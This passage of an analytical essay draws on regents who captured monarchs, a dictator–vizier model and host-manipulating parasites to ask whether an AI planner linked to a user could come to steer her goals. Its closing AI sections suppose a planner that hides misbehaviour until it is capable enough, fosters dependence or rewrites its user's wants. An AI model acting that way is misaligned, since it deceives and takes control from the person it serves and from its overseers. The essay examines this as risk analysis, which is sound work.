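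Yet the family did not take the royal title until 64 years after Tertry. An earlier mayor, Grimoald, had sent a dead king's young son to an Irish monastery in about 656 and put his own son on the throne. Rivals soon had Grimoald killed. Other nobles could tolerate a powerful mayor, whom they might hope to replace, more easily than a new royal family. In 743, with several regions in revolt, Charles's sons made another Merovingian, Childeric III, king.

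By 751 the revolts were over, and Charles's son Pepin the Short ruled alone. He asked the pope whether a man without power should be called king, and the pope replied that the title should go to the man who had the power. Frankish nobles then acclaimed Pepin as king and bishops anointed him. The Church's support gave him the legitimacy that Grimoald had lacked. Pepin's men cut off Childeric's long hair, the mark of his dynasty, and sent him to a monastery.

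### Regents behind regents in Japan

The Fujiwara family governed Japan for about two centuries by marrying its daughters to emperors, without having its own army or taking the throne. A daughter's son grew up in her family's house and became emperor as a boy, with his Fujiwara grandfather as regent. When he was old enough to form his own views, the family encouraged him to abdicate in favour of another child. Fujiwara no Yoshifusa began this practice in 858 as regent for his grandson. Fujiwara no Michinaga, who dominated the court around the year 1000, married four daughters to emperors and had three grandsons on the throne. The family also controlled senior appointments and drew income from large estates.

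Taking the throne would have gained the Fujiwara little. Emperors claimed descent from the sun goddess, which no Fujiwara could do, and the family already had its own grandsons on the throne. But its control depended on having daughters to marry to emperors and grandsons to succeed them. In 1068 Go-Sanjō became emperor as a grown man whose mother was not a Fujiwara, and he began to challenge the family's estates. His son abdicated and ruled from retirement, taking over the controlling role that Fujiwara grandfathers had held.

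The Hōjō family relied on warriors instead. In the 1180s and 1190s Minamoto no Yoritomo set up a military government in eastern Japan under the title of shogun, the emperor's supreme commander. After he died, his widow, Hōjō Masako, and her father took charge of his young sons, and from 1203 the Hōjō governed as the shogun's regents. They controlled the warriors' council, the courts that settled land disputes, and many of the appointments to provincial posts. When a retired emperor raised an army against them in 1221, the Hōjō defeated it, exiled him, and gave thousands of confiscated estates to their supporters.

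Yoritomo's line had died out by then. The Hōjō were a minor provincial family, and greater warrior houses would have resented a Hōjō shogun. The Hōjō therefore brought a small Fujiwara child from the capital to fill the post, and later a series of imperial princes. They tended to send each shogun home once he had grown up and acquired followers. By the early 1320s an emperor reigned, a shogun held military authority in his name, Hōjō Takatoki led the government that acted for the shogun, and Takatoki's steward made many of the decisions. Hōjō rule lasted 130 years, until Emperor Go-Daigo and several of the shogunate's leading vassals destroyed the family in 1333.

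### The Ranas of Nepal

One night in September 1846, men led by Jung Bahadur, an army officer in Nepal, killed dozens of rival nobles at the royal armoury. He became prime minister, and within a year he had replaced the king with the king's son. His family, who took the name Rana, made the post hereditary and passed it from brother to brother. They held the senior army commands, married into the royal family, treated surplus revenue as their own, and kept the kings under watch inside the palace.

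The Ranas left the dynasty in place because soldiers and villagers revered the king, and foreign governments dealt with Nepal in his name. The value of the title became clear in November 1950, when King Tribhuvan drove out of the palace, supposedly on a hunting trip, and took refuge in the Indian embassy. The Ranas crowned his three-year-old grandson. India refused to recognise the boy, an armed uprising spread, and in February 1951 Tribhuvan returned and a new government ended 104 years of Rana rule.

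### Able ministers who stayed servants

Cardinal Richelieu directed French policy from 1624 until his death in 1642. He had a fortune, a network of clients and several fortresses, but he never stopped worrying about the king's opinion of him. In November 1630 Louis XIII's mother demanded his dismissal, and courtiers began to congratulate his expected successor. Louis decided to keep Richelieu, and his mother ended up in exile. Louis and Richelieu wanted many of the same things, including a weaker Spain and more obedient nobles, so it is hard to say whose goals governed when they agreed, but in the crisis of 1630 everyone at court waited for the king's decision.

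Bairam Khan, who also had an army, became regent of the Mughal empire in 1556 for the 13-year-old Akbar and won the battle that saved the boy's throne. Four years later Akbar, encouraged by his foster mother and her relatives, announced that he would rule for himself. Many of Bairam's officers went over to Akbar. Bairam rebelled and lost, and Akbar pardoned him and sent him on a pilgrimage to Mecca.

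Oboi was one of four regents for the Kangxi emperor, who became emperor of China in 1661 at age six. He pushed the other regents aside, had one of them executed over the emperor's objections, and filled offices with his supporters. In 1669 the 15-year-old emperor had him arrested at court. Oboi came from one of the three army divisions that answered directly to the emperor, and no division tried to free him.

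Otto von Bismarck usually got his way with Wilhelm I, often by threatening to resign. The threat stopped working in 1890, because the 31-year-old Wilhelm II was willing to accept his resignation. In one of their last quarrels, Bismarck invoked an 1852 order that required Prussian ministers to go through him before advising the king, and Wilhelm told him to withdraw it. The constitution, which Bismarck himself had written, let the emperor dismiss the chancellor, and the army took its oath to the monarch. Within months of Bismarck's departure, Germany let his secret treaty with Russia lapse. By the counterfactual test, Bismarck's goals had governed much of foreign policy, but only while the emperor allowed it.

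A ruler who removes one regent may leave his heir with another. *Child Emperor vs Empress Dowager Regency in the Western Xia* (2020) describes how Yizong, a boy emperor in what is now north-western China, ruled under his uncle's regency and began to defy him by taking a wife of the uncle's son as his consort. Yizong got rid of his uncle in 1061. When he died six years later, his heir was a child, and the consort, now Empress Dowager Liang, became regent. By the time a child ruler comes of age, the regent has had years to place supporters at court and in the army.

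### Ability and an independent base

Bismarck was at least as able as most of the Fujiwara, who inherited their positions. Takatoki, the last important Hōjō, had a reputation for caring mainly about dog fights. So great ability didn't guarantee that a minister would keep control, and families could keep it for generations without great ability.

An independent power base seems to matter more, but the argument is circular if we infer the base from the outcome. Had Oboi's troops rescued him, historians would now say that he had a base of his own. A fairer test uses something contemporaries could have seen beforehand, such as whether the minister's post would normally pass to his relatives whatever the ruler wanted. It did for the later mayors, the Fujiwara, the Hōjō and the Ranas, but none of the four ministers who stayed servants could count on that. This fits the idea that a minister's goals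 govern when the ruler can't choose a different minister, and that the right to appoint and dismiss him is a control point.

Eight cases chosen because they are well known can't establish that rule. Ability and the base are also harder to separate than this suggests, since it took someone as able as Charles Martel or Jung Bahadur to build the position that less gifted relatives inherited. The Fujiwara show that armed force isn't always necessary. The ruling families all needed the cooperation of people who stood to lose if the family fell, whether warriors, officials or an emperor's mother.

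### Why a ruler might choose a worse minister

Rulers who know this history have a reason to avoid very able ministers. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator's choice of vizier, or chief minister. In their model, the vizier learns of a plot against the dictator and can stay loyal or join it. A competent vizier is better at judging how strong the plotters are, which makes him more useful to the dictator but also more dangerous, because he knows when he would gain from treason.

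Some simple numbers show the mechanism. Suppose that three plots in ten would succeed if the vizier joined them, and that none would succeed otherwise. Joining a successful plot is worth 10 more to him than staying loyal, and joining a failed one is worth 10 less. A vizier who can't tell strong plots from weak ones can expect

0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4

from joining, so he never does. One who judges perfectly joins the three strong plots, and the dictator loses his throne in 30% of cases.

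There is a sharp cut-off between these extremes. Suppose the vizier judges both kinds of plot correctly with probability c. The probability that he thinks a plot is strong and is right is then 0.3c, and the probability that he thinks it is strong and is wrong is 0.7(1 − c). He gains from treason only if the first probability is larger, which requires c to be above 0.7. A vizier who is right 65% of the time is therefore completely loyal, while one who is right 80% of the time betrays the dictator successfully in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of plots.

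The cut-off depends on how secure the dictator is. If half of all plots would succeed with the vizier's help, any vizier who judges plots better than a coin toss is a threat. Egorov and Sonin therefore concluded that weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to hire mediocre viziers. Paying the vizier more can raise the cut-off. Suppose three plots in ten are strong and loyalty becomes worth 5 more to him. He then gains only 5 from a successful plot and loses 15 from a failed one, so the cut-off rises from 0.7 to 0.875.

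One of the two economists called this a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts. In later models, the same trade-off arises for other reasons. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) bases it on what subordinates could expect if they no longer served the dictator. In a more recent model by Egorov and Sonin, repression makes a revolt less likely but gives the dictator more to lose, so he cares more about loyalty and gets worse advice. Gehlbach and two co-authors are working on a version in which the agent can try to become the principal, as Pepin did.

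Something similar may apply to whole governing classes. The Fairbank Center's *How an Emperor Can Lose His Power* reports the political scientist Yuhua Wang's finding that Chinese emperors tended to reign longer when the state was weak. Under the late Tang dynasty, the elite deposed five of twelve emperors. In VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, Wang argues that an elite united enough to strengthen the state is also united enough to revolt, so emperors who wanted to survive kept the elite divided.

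The model gives little reassurance to someone choosing an AI planner. A planner of modest ability might behave well only because it couldn't recognise an opportunity to misbehave. Its record would then be no basis for predicting how a more capable successor would behave.

### Monarchs' ability and the fortunes of states

*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) found that European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries did much better under capable monarchs than under incapable ones. If able ministers had generally taken over from feeble monarchs, a monarch's ability would have made little difference to the state. The paper builds on the work of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist who in 1906 and 1913 graded monarchs' mental ability and the condition of their states. For 339 reigns in 13 states, he rated 123 rulers as clearly capable, 128 as clearly incapable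 and 88 as neither.

Woods may have rated kings as clever because their countries had prospered. To avoid this problem, Ottinger and Voigtländer used each monarch's degree of inbreeding. Royal cousins had married one another for centuries without knowing the risks, and the throne normally went to the next in line regardless of ability. A monarch's degree of inbreeding was therefore almost random with respect to the state of the country. They measured it as the probability, in percent, that both copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins and 25 for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, scored 25.36 because of earlier marriages between relatives in his family tree.

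In the 238 reigns with enough information, more inbred monarchs were less able, and their states did worse. Using only the differences in ability that inbreeding predicts, Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in a monarch's ability enlarged the state's territory by 16% and its urban population by 14% over a reign. The results were similar when they left out periods of regency, and when they counted only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' own.

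A monarch's ability made almost no difference where parliaments or other institutions substantially limited royal power. In England it mattered about as much as in France and Spain until 1600, but had no detectable effect afterwards. Without substantial limits, the monarch's ability evidently mattered, even though many weak kings must have had cleverer ministers. If those ministers had simply taken over and governed well, one might expect them to have made up for the king's weakness, but they didn't fully do so.

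But how well a state was governed does not show who governed it. A state could decline under a weak king because a minister had captured him and was enriching his own relatives. Ottinger and Voigtländer measured the ability of monarchs but not of ministers, and neither their ratings nor their maps record whose goals a policy served. A king's ability may have mattered partly through his appointments. A historian they quote describes Carlos II as incapable of either choosing his ministers or keeping them in power, while another praises the able Carlos III, who ruled Spain from 1759, for choosing capable ones. A monarch who chose ministers well could govern through people who knew far more than he did about finance or war.

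### Child rulers and the missing count of puppets

Nobody seems to have counted how often regents or ministers really ruled in place of a monarch. The largest relevant dataset covers 961 monarchs in 42 European states from 1000 to 1800. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, compiled it to study how succession rules affected a monarch's chance of being deposed. Domestic opponents deposed 16% of monarchs where the eldest son inherited, 49% where nobles elected the king, and 57% where the throne passed to the king's brothers.

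Monarchs who came to the throne young were somewhat less likely to be deposed than those who came to it older, though the difference was statistically significant under only one of Kokkonen and Sundell's two ways of counting depositions. They suggest that a young ruler can promise supporters many years of rewards. They also treat a regent as a servant of the child he rules for. Such data would count Childeric III as king until he was deposed and tonsured, and would count a puppet king who died naturally on the throne as a success.

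*Matriarch for the Patriarch* (2025), a study of Chinese regencies, uses new data on child emperors and finds that their rule was more stable under female regents. Custom protected these women from purges and discouraged them from seizing power. A regent with less to fear from the emperor's coming of age has less reason to prevent it, and one who can't easily take the throne is a smaller threat to him. But a stable reign doesn't mean that the emperor was in control, and Empress Dowager Liang's son was not.

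Most child rulers are much less famous than the victims of usurpers, so people who reason from history about powerful advisers are more likely to remember a usurper such as Pepin than a guardian who kept his king on the throne. In History Today's *Minor Monarchs*, the historian Emily Joan Ward counts nearly 100 rulers in Europe and Byzantium who succeeded before the age of 15 between 500 and 1500, and argues that a child's accession did not inevitably bring instability. When the nine-year-old Henry III became king of England during a civil war in 1216, the barons made William Marshal his guardian. Marshal won the war, and Henry was still king when Marshal died in 1219.

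### Who wrote the accounts

Much of what people believe about the last Merovingians comes from Einhard, a courtier of Pepin's son Charlemagne. In Einhard's account, the king had nothing left but his title, his long hair and a single poor estate, travelled by ox-cart, and gave ambassadors the answers he had been told to give. Einhard owed his career to the family that had deposed this king, and depicting the Merovingians as useless helped justify Pepin's coup.

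Historians have since revised the picture of the "do-nothing kings". Childebert III, who reigned from 694 to 711, when Pepin of Herstal was at his strongest, issued court judgments against Pepin's own family, which a pure puppet would hardly have done. Real power probably moved to the mayors later and less steadily than Einhard's readers would suppose, and the mayors did not have complete control throughout the 64 years from Tertry to Pepin the Short's coronation.

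The sources for the other cases have the same problem. The main chronicle of the early shogunate dates from the time of Hōjō rule and favours the family. Akbar commissioned the history that describes his break with Bairam Khan. Oboi's reputation as a tyrant began with the emperor who imprisoned him and, decades later, restored some of his honours. Usurpers had reason to make rulers look feeble, and rulers who broke free had reason to make ministers look overbearing, so both kinds of account exaggerate how much control the minister had.

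### Where an AI differs from a minister

These ministers were all human, and aging often favored the ruler. Kangxi and Akbar grew up, and Bismarck was 74 when he lost power. Even families that passed power down for generations were vulnerable at each succession. In 1885, a group of Rana nephews murdered their uncle, the prime minister, and took his place. An AI planner doesn't age or need an heir, and its abilities might grow faster than its user's.

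Rulers also broke free with the help of people who could do the minister's job. Many nobles at Akbar's court wanted Bairam's post and were more or less qualified for it, whereas an implanted planner might have no competitor. A minister's rivals could also guess what he wanted, because they also wanted things like land, offices, and good marriages for their children. An AI might want none of these, so the record gives no reason to assume that it would seek power as Jung Bahadur did. But if it did, that might be harder to notice.

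The usefulness of a ruler's title may carry over better to a human-AI system. The Fujiwara and the Ranas kept a powerless ruler because others obeyed orders given in his name. A planner would depend on the teacher's legal standing, since only she can sign a lease or consent to surgery. Her name on every document would not show that her goals governed, but she could withdraw it, as Tribhuvan did when he drove to the embassy. He became king under the Ranas at five and still wanted to be rid of them at 44, whereas a planner with write access to his brain would have had those 39 years to change what he wanted.

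## Experiments and field studies on parasites that change host behaviour

Some parasites change their host's behaviour by releasing chemicals into its brain, blood or muscles. The host then does something that helps the parasite reproduce, such as climbing to a spot from which rain will spread a virus. A parasite and its host are tightly coupled, and the host is usually much more capable. A caterpillar can see, walk and find food, while a virus has no nervous system. Yet a virus can affect where a caterpillar dies, so the more capable component of a coupled system doesn't always set its direction.

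A parasite doesn't have goals the way a regent does, so the counterfactual test needs adapting. Biologists say an outcome is in a parasite's interest if it leaves the parasite with more descendants. Under the adapted test, a parasite's interests govern part of its host's behaviour if the host would have behaved differently had a different outcome been in the parasite's interest.

### Genes with effects outside the body

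An organism's phenotype is the set of traits that its genes help to produce, such as its eye colour. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that an organism's genes also have effects outside its body. A beaver's genes affect its dam, and a parasite's genes can affect what its host does. If a fungus causes an ant to bite a leaf, the bite is part of the fungus's *extended phenotype*. Natural selection can then make the bite better at spreading spores, just as it can improve the spores themselves.

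Dawkins and John Krebs had explained in 1979 why one side might win such a contest. Their *life-dinner principle* comes from a fable in which a rabbit outruns a fox because the rabbit is running for its life and the fox only for its dinner. Suppose each animal has one such chase in its lifetime, and a trait raises its chance of winning by five percentage points but reduces its offspring by 1% in other ways. A rabbit that loses the chase loses all its future offspring, so the trait gives it a net gain of 5% − 1% = 4%. If a fox that loses the chase has only 2% fewer offspring, the trait gives it a benefit of 0.1% and a net loss of 0.9%, so the trait spreads among rabbits but not among foxes.

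A parasite often has more at stake than its host. A virus that never gets out of its caterpillar has no descendants, but most caterpillars may never catch the virus. If one in 200 does, even a perfect defence saves only 0.5% of caterpillars, and it won't spread if it reduces each caterpillar's offspring by 1%. *Behavioral Immunity in Insects* points out that parasites also tend to evolve faster, because they often have larger populations and shorter generations. The review also notes that biologists know of many more cases of parasites manipulating insects than of insects protecting themselves through behaviour.

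### A virus that makes caterpillars climb

Healthy gypsy moth caterpillars feed on leaves at night and hide from birds in bark or soil during the day. Caterpillars dying of a baculovirus climb to the treetop, where their bodies liquefy and release millions of virus particles. In *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype*, Hoover, Grove and colleagues (2011) suspected that a viral gene, *egt*, causes the climbing. The gene encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone.

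Researchers infected caterpillars with six versions of a virus and put each caterpillar in a tall bottle lined with mesh. Two versions were natural, two had a disabled *egt* gene, and two had the gene disabled and then restored. The caterpillars all behaved similarly until late in the infection. Then those infected with a virus that lacked a working *egt* gene returned to the bottom and died there, while the others died high up.

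This experiment was unusually clean because it changed one gene in one component and left the other component alone. However, it removed a means of influence without changing the virus's interests. The gene may also work less directly than the result suggests. According to *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour*, a 2015 study of a related virus in another moth, *egt* keeps the caterpillar alive for longer, and caterpillars infected with a virus that lacks the gene may die before the stage at which they would climb. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* notes that deleting *egt* from two other baculoviruses does not change host behaviour. A different viral gene affects how far some infected caterpillars wander but not how high they climb.

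### Muscles, brains and a precise sting

An *Ophiocordyceps* fungus has a similar problem to the virus, because ants remove corpses from their nests before the fungus can sprout. *Behavioral mechanisms and morphological symptoms of zombie ants dying from fungal infection* (Hughes, Andersen and colleagues, 2011) describes infected carpenter ants in a Thai rainforest that left their nests in the canopy, descended to the plants below and bit into the veins on the undersides of leaves. The ants died there, and the fungus later grew out of their heads and dropped spores.

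Fredericksen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Three-dimensional visualization and a deep-learning model reveal complex fungal parasite networks*, examined ants at the moment of the bite and found fungal cells throughout the body but none in the brain, which many people had assumed the fungus took over. The cells had invaded muscle fibres and joined into networks around them. In Penn State's *'Zombie ant' brains left intact by fungal parasite*, David Hughes, the senior researcher, compared the fungus to a puppeteer pulling a marionette's strings.

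The images show where the fungus is but not how it controls the ant. Hughes told Palmer (2018), in *What Zombie Ants Are Teaching Us About Fungal Infections*, that he suspected chemicals from the fungus made the leg muscles contract. He had "no idea" how the bite happened but thought the brain was involved. Some other fungi do enter the brains of living insects, according to the review *Mechanisms behind the Madness*.

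*Sensory Arsenal on the Stinger of the Parasitoid Jewel Wasp* describes how the wasp stings a cockroach twice. The first sting, in the thorax, paralyses the front legs for three to five minutes. The second goes through the neck into the brain, and afterwards the cockroach can still walk but hardly ever starts to. The wasp leads it to a nest, lays an egg on its leg and seals the entrance, and the larva eats the cockroach alive.

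About 80% of the venom from the second sting goes into the brain proper, and the rest into a smaller cluster of nerve cells nearby. *Parasitoid wasp venom re-programs host behavior* reports that a stung cockroach largely stops walking and running to escape but can still fly, swim and turn itself over. The main target is the central complex, a region that helps control movement. Injecting an anaesthetic there can reduce a cockroach's spontaneous walking, according to *Parasitoid wasp venom manipulates host innate behavior via subtype-specific dopamine receptor activation*. The central complex is therefore a good example of a control point, because once the cockroach stops walking on its own, the wasp can lead it without having to control each leg.

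In the shared wheelchair analogy, the fungus may act on the motors, while the wasp changes how hard the man pushes the joystick. If no larva eats the cockroach, the lethargy caused by the sting wears off after three to seven days. However, Borbor, Nordio and Libersat (2025), in *Behavioral recovery profiling of cockroaches stung by the venomous wasp Ampulex compressa*, found that a second sting a month later caused less of the frantic grooming that normally comes first, so some change in the cockroach had outlasted its lethargy.

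### Fish that birds find easy to catch

These experiments don't measure how much the parasite gains. Lafferty and Morris (1996) tried to measure this in *Altered Behavior of Parasitized Killifish Increases Susceptibility to Predation*, which studied a flatworm that forms cysts on the brains of California killifish and matures only in birds. In an aquarium, they counted movements that a bird might notice, such as darting to the surface or turning to flash a silvery side. The 18 infected fish averaged 21 of these movements in half an hour, and the 6 uninfected fish averaged 5.3.

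They then put 95 infected and 53 uninfected fish in each of two lagoon pens, one open to birds and one under netting. After 20 days, the netted pen had lost four infected and three uninfected fish. In the open pen, birds were 10 to 30 times as likely to eat an infected fish as an uninfected one. The range is wide partly because birds ate so few uninfected fish; the open pen lost four, one more than the netted pen.

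The infected and uninfected fish also came from different places, so they might have behaved differently for reasons other than infection. Weinersmith, Nadler and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Infections with Euhaplorchis californiensis and a Small Cyathocotylid Increase Conspicuous Behaviors*, avoided this problem by raising killifish from eggs and infecting some of them once or twice a week. Infection still increased conspicuous behaviour, but only 1.8-fold, compared with about fourfold in the 1996 study. Weinersmith and colleagues suggest that the effect may be stronger when a predator is attacking.

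Weinersmith and colleagues also infected fish with a second flatworm, which lives in muscle and connective tissue. It increased conspicuous behaviour 2.5-fold, more than the worm on the brain did. Like the ant fungus, it evidently changes behaviour without being in or on the brain. A parasite that changes behaviour can also be small. In the wild, the brain flatworms make up at most 1.7% of a killifish's mass.

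### Two parasites with opposite interests

The adapted counterfactual test requires a parasite whose interests change while its host stays the same. The tapeworm *Schistocephalus solidus* comes close. It lives first in a copepod, a tiny freshwater crustacean, then in a stickleback, and finally in a bird. A young tapeworm dies if a stickleback eats its copepod too soon, but after about ten days it can infect fish and needs a stickleback to eat the copepod.

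Hafer and Milinski (2015), in *When parasites disagree*, infected laboratory-bred copepods with tapeworms, then dropped their container by 3 millimetres to imitate a failed attack by a fish. A copepod that keeps still for the next minute is harder for a predator to find. Copepods with a young tapeworm moved less than uninfected ones, but became more active when the tapeworm was ready for its next host, even though their own interest in staying alive hadn't changed. However, a single mature tapeworm didn't make its copepod measurably more active than an uninfected one, so the increase in this experiment came mostly from the parasite no longer protecting its host.

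Hafer and Milinski also infected some copepods twice, a week apart. From day 13 to day 17, being eaten by a fish would benefit the older tapeworm but kill the younger one. During this period, the copepods behaved like those with only an older tapeworm. If both tapeworms had kept their usual influence, the copepods' activity should have been between that of copepods with only an older tapeworm and that of copepods with only a younger one. The result was the same in a second experiment, which paired an older tapeworm with two young ones of about the same combined volume. Hafer and Milinski conclude that the older tapeworm sabotages the younger one's manipulation.

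The first experiment had only 18 doubly infected copepods, so the younger tapeworm might still have had a small influence. But it clearly didn't win, even though it had a stronger effect on the host when alone. On a simple reading of the life-dinner principle, it should have won because it had more to lose, since an early transfer kills the younger tapeworm and a late one only delays the older.

Hafer and Milinski suggest why it might not. If copepods with an older tapeworm rarely survive long enough for a second one to mature, the younger tapeworm will usually die whatever it does, and natural selection will hardly favour resistance. The stakes therefore matter only in proportion to the chance that resisting would help. Resisting would likewise do little for an infected caterpillar when it starts to climb, because it is about to die anyway.

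Different parasite species can conflict too. In *Inter- and intraspecific conflicts between parasites over host manipulation*, Hafer and Milinski (2016) found that a mature nematode worm completely suppressed the influence of any young parasite in the same copepod, while a mature tapeworm only partly suppressed that of a young nematode.

### The dispute about *Toxoplasma*

*Toxoplasma gondii* is the best-known example of a parasite manipulating mammals, and among the most disputed. This single-celled parasite can infect any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats, so it benefits when a cat eats an infected rat. *Fatal attraction in rats infected with Toxoplasma gondii* (Berdoy, Webster and Macdonald, 2000) reported that infection weakened rats' inborn aversion to the smell of cats and sometimes turned it into attraction.

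Webster (2025), in *Who makes the decisions?*, describes a test of whether infection changes how rats respond to the smell of cats. Each rat spent the night in a pen two metres square, with a different smell in each corner: its own bedding, plain water, rabbit urine and cat urine. People who didn't know which rats were infected scored 670 hours of video. Uninfected rats avoided the cat urine, but infected rats did not. The two groups responded alike to rabbit urine, and later studies found no difference between them with dog, mink or fox odours. Infected rats also did as well as uninfected rats in mating and in competing for social rank, which sick animals probably would not have done.

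Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma gondii*, found a much less specific effect in mice. Given a choice of smells, infected mice spent more time than uninfected mice near those of a fox and a guinea pig, but were not particularly attracted to a bobcat's. They were also bolder around an anaesthetised rat, a predator of mice, and readily touched an experimenter's hand. Behaviour changed more in mice with more parasite cysts in their brains. Boillat and colleagues concluded that the infection reduces caution in general, probably through inflammation.

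Both findings may be right, because the species differ. Webster argues that rats are the better test, since infection can make mice visibly ill. The amount of parasite in the brain may not fully explain the behaviour change in mice either. In *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013) found that mice stayed unafraid of cat urine even after their bodies had cleared most of the parasites.

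How the parasite might target fear of cats also remains unclear. Webster and her collaborators found that infected nerve cells released 350% more dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, and suspected that an enzyme made by the parasite was responsible. But when other groups deleted one of the parasite's genes for the enzyme, infected mice showed the same changes in behaviour.

A general loss of caution would still help *Toxoplasma* when a cat was near, but it would also make mice easier prey for foxes, in which the parasite can't reproduce sexually. The parasite's interests would then explain much less of the mouse's behaviour.

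The evidence that *Toxoplasma* changes human behaviour is weak. *Fatal Attraction Phenomenon in Humans*, a 2011 study, reported that infected men found the smell of cats more attractive than uninfected men did, while infected women found it less attractive than uninfected women did. *Toxoplasma gondii as a Direct Cause of Reproductive Dysfunction*, a 2026 review, cites a study of women that found no significant link between infection and financial risk-taking. Webster considers the link with schizophrenia consistent but describes the evidence for some other disorders as "variable and/or questionable". Most such research compares people who are already infected with people who aren't, so differences in their habits might predate the infection. Cats also rarely eat people, so any effect on human behaviour would presumably be a by-product. California sea otters with brain inflammation from *Toxoplasma*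 were 3.7 times as likely as uninfected otters to suffer shark attacks, which don't benefit the parasite.

### Adaptation or illness

Parasites usually affect their hosts less strongly than the famous cases suggest. *The Evolution and Ecology of Host Manipulation in Helminth Parasites* (Hafer‐Hahmann, 2026) combined 207 studies of parasitic worms that pass from prey to predator. Mature worms increased their hosts' exposure to predators by an average of 0.72 standard deviations. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average infected animal is more exposed than about 76% of uninfected ones, so many infected animals still behave quite normally. Immature worms had no clear effect on average. In hosts with both, the effect was 0.74, about the same as with mature worms alone, which fits the copepod experiments.

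Even 0.72 may be too high. Less precise studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that researchers and journals had left disappointing results unpublished. The effect of mature worms was also smaller when researchers infected the animals themselves (0.47) than in natural infections (0.85), much as the killifish effect shrank when Weinersmith and colleagues infected the fish themselves.

Hafer‐Hahmann counted any change that would plausibly help a worm reach its next host, because biologists disagree about which changes are adaptations. An infected animal may behave oddly just because it is ill or hungry. *Zombies without puppeteers*, a September 2026 paper about a parasite of paper wasps, points out that a wasp may desert its nest because of injury or sickness. If the wasp happens to end up somewhere useful to the parasite, the parasite benefits without any special means of control.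 *Adaptive host responses to infection can resemble parasitic manipulation* (2023) argues that the change may even be good for the host.

If a sick wasp would leave its nest whether or not leaving helped the parasite, the parasite's interests don't govern its departure. Similarly, a badly designed planner might confuse the teacher so much that she relied on it more, though nothing in its software favoured that result.

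Precise timing and targeting are the best evidence of adaptation. Illness alone is unlikely to explain effects on a copepod that fade just as its tapeworm becomes able to infect a fish. Some infected snails and small crustaceans behave in ways that should expose them to birds, which can host their parasites, while protecting them from fish, which can't. But *How cunning is the puppet-master?* (2022), which describes those cases, found that sticklebacks with the tapeworm appeared fearless in general. In *An experimental conflict of interest between parasites*, sticklebacks with young tapeworms were no more cautious than uninfected fish, and sometimes less so. Hunger would explain that better than manipulation, since a growing tapeworm uses its host's energy from the start.

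Comparing related parasites can also help distinguish manipulation from simple damage. *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site* (2026) reports that one kind of parasitic wasp strongly changes where infected aphids go to die, while another does so only when it is about to go dormant. If simple damage were responsible, the effect would probably vary less. But the aphid might benefit too, because most of its neighbours are its clones, and leaving the colony could take the danger away from them.

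### From parasites to AI planners

A virus can steer a caterpillar, a far more complex organism. This is mildly encouraging for a person joined to a far more capable AI, because it suggests that the less capable part of a system can control the other. But it also means that an AI wouldn't have to be cleverer than its user to steer her.

Over many generations, viruses whose hosts died high up left more descendants, so the behaviour could evolve without the virus working out that a treetop was a good place for its host to die. As with the thermostat and its designers, the goal-directed behaviour belongs to the virus together with the process that shaped it. A company could shape an AI product in much the same way by testing new versions and keeping whichever retained the most subscribers. Within weeks rather than millennia, the planner could become good at making the teacher depend on it without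 understanding her or having that aim.

The life-dinner principle might favour the company. It could go out of business if subscribers left, whereas a subscriber loses little each time they get slightly slanted advice. Stigler's argument about regulation has the same structure. But the teacher has far more at stake than the company in a decision as large as moving to another city.

All these parasites influence only a few behaviours, and they do so to reproduce. A fungus can get an ant to a leaf, but the planner would have to get the teacher to sign a lease, find new pupils and explain the move to her sister. Parasites show that a simple component can exploit a control point, but running a life takes much more than that. Many of them also need their host to die. Parasites that pass from mother to offspring, as the bacterium *Wolbachia* usually does, depend on their host's reproduction. They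 therefore have a stake in at least some hosts doing well, which makes them more like a company with paying customers.

Hosts can evolve defences, and those that haven't had the chance may be easier to manipulate. Weinersmith and colleagues cite a study of a parasitic worm that changes how freshwater crustaceans respond to light. The worm had more effect on crustaceans from places where it didn't occur than on those that had evolved alongside it. People have never lived alongside an AI that could write to their neurons, but unlike a caterpillar, they can respond within a lifetime, for example by listening to a worried sister or banning a product.

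## Comparative and experimental evidence on endosymbiosis

Most of these parasites eventually leave their hosts, but some organisms stay. In *endosymbiosis*, one organism lives inside the cells or body of another, and after enough generations the two may become a single organism. Most human cells contain hundreds or thousands of mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's usable energy. Mitochondria descend from a free-living bacterium that long ago merged with another organism whose interests were separate from its own.

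### How a bacterium became part of the cell

The merger probably happened more than 1.5 billion years ago, between the bacterium that became the mitochondrion and a host from the archaea, another branch of single-celled life. Nobody knows whether the host swallowed the bacterium or the bacterium invaded the host. The bacterium's free-living relatives commonly have thousands of genes. A human mitochondrion has 37, only 13 of which code for proteins, although it needs more than a thousand proteins to work. The cell makes the rest from genes in its nucleus and imports them into the mitochondrion.

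Some of the bacterium's genes disappeared because the host already supplied what they had provided. Others moved to the nucleus. A cell has many mitochondria, so it survives when one breaks open, and pieces of the broken mitochondrion's DNA can end up in the nucleus. Most of these pieces do nothing. Occasionally one acquires a DNA sequence that turns it on and another that directs its protein back to the mitochondria. The cell then no longer needs the original gene, and mutations can destroy it without harm. DNA rarely moves the other way, so genes gradually collect in the nucleus.

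Moving from a mitochondrion to the nucleus also changes how a gene can leave more copies. A mitochondrial gene can do so if its mitochondrion divides faster than the others in the same cell, whereas a nuclear gene usually does so only if the whole cell does well.

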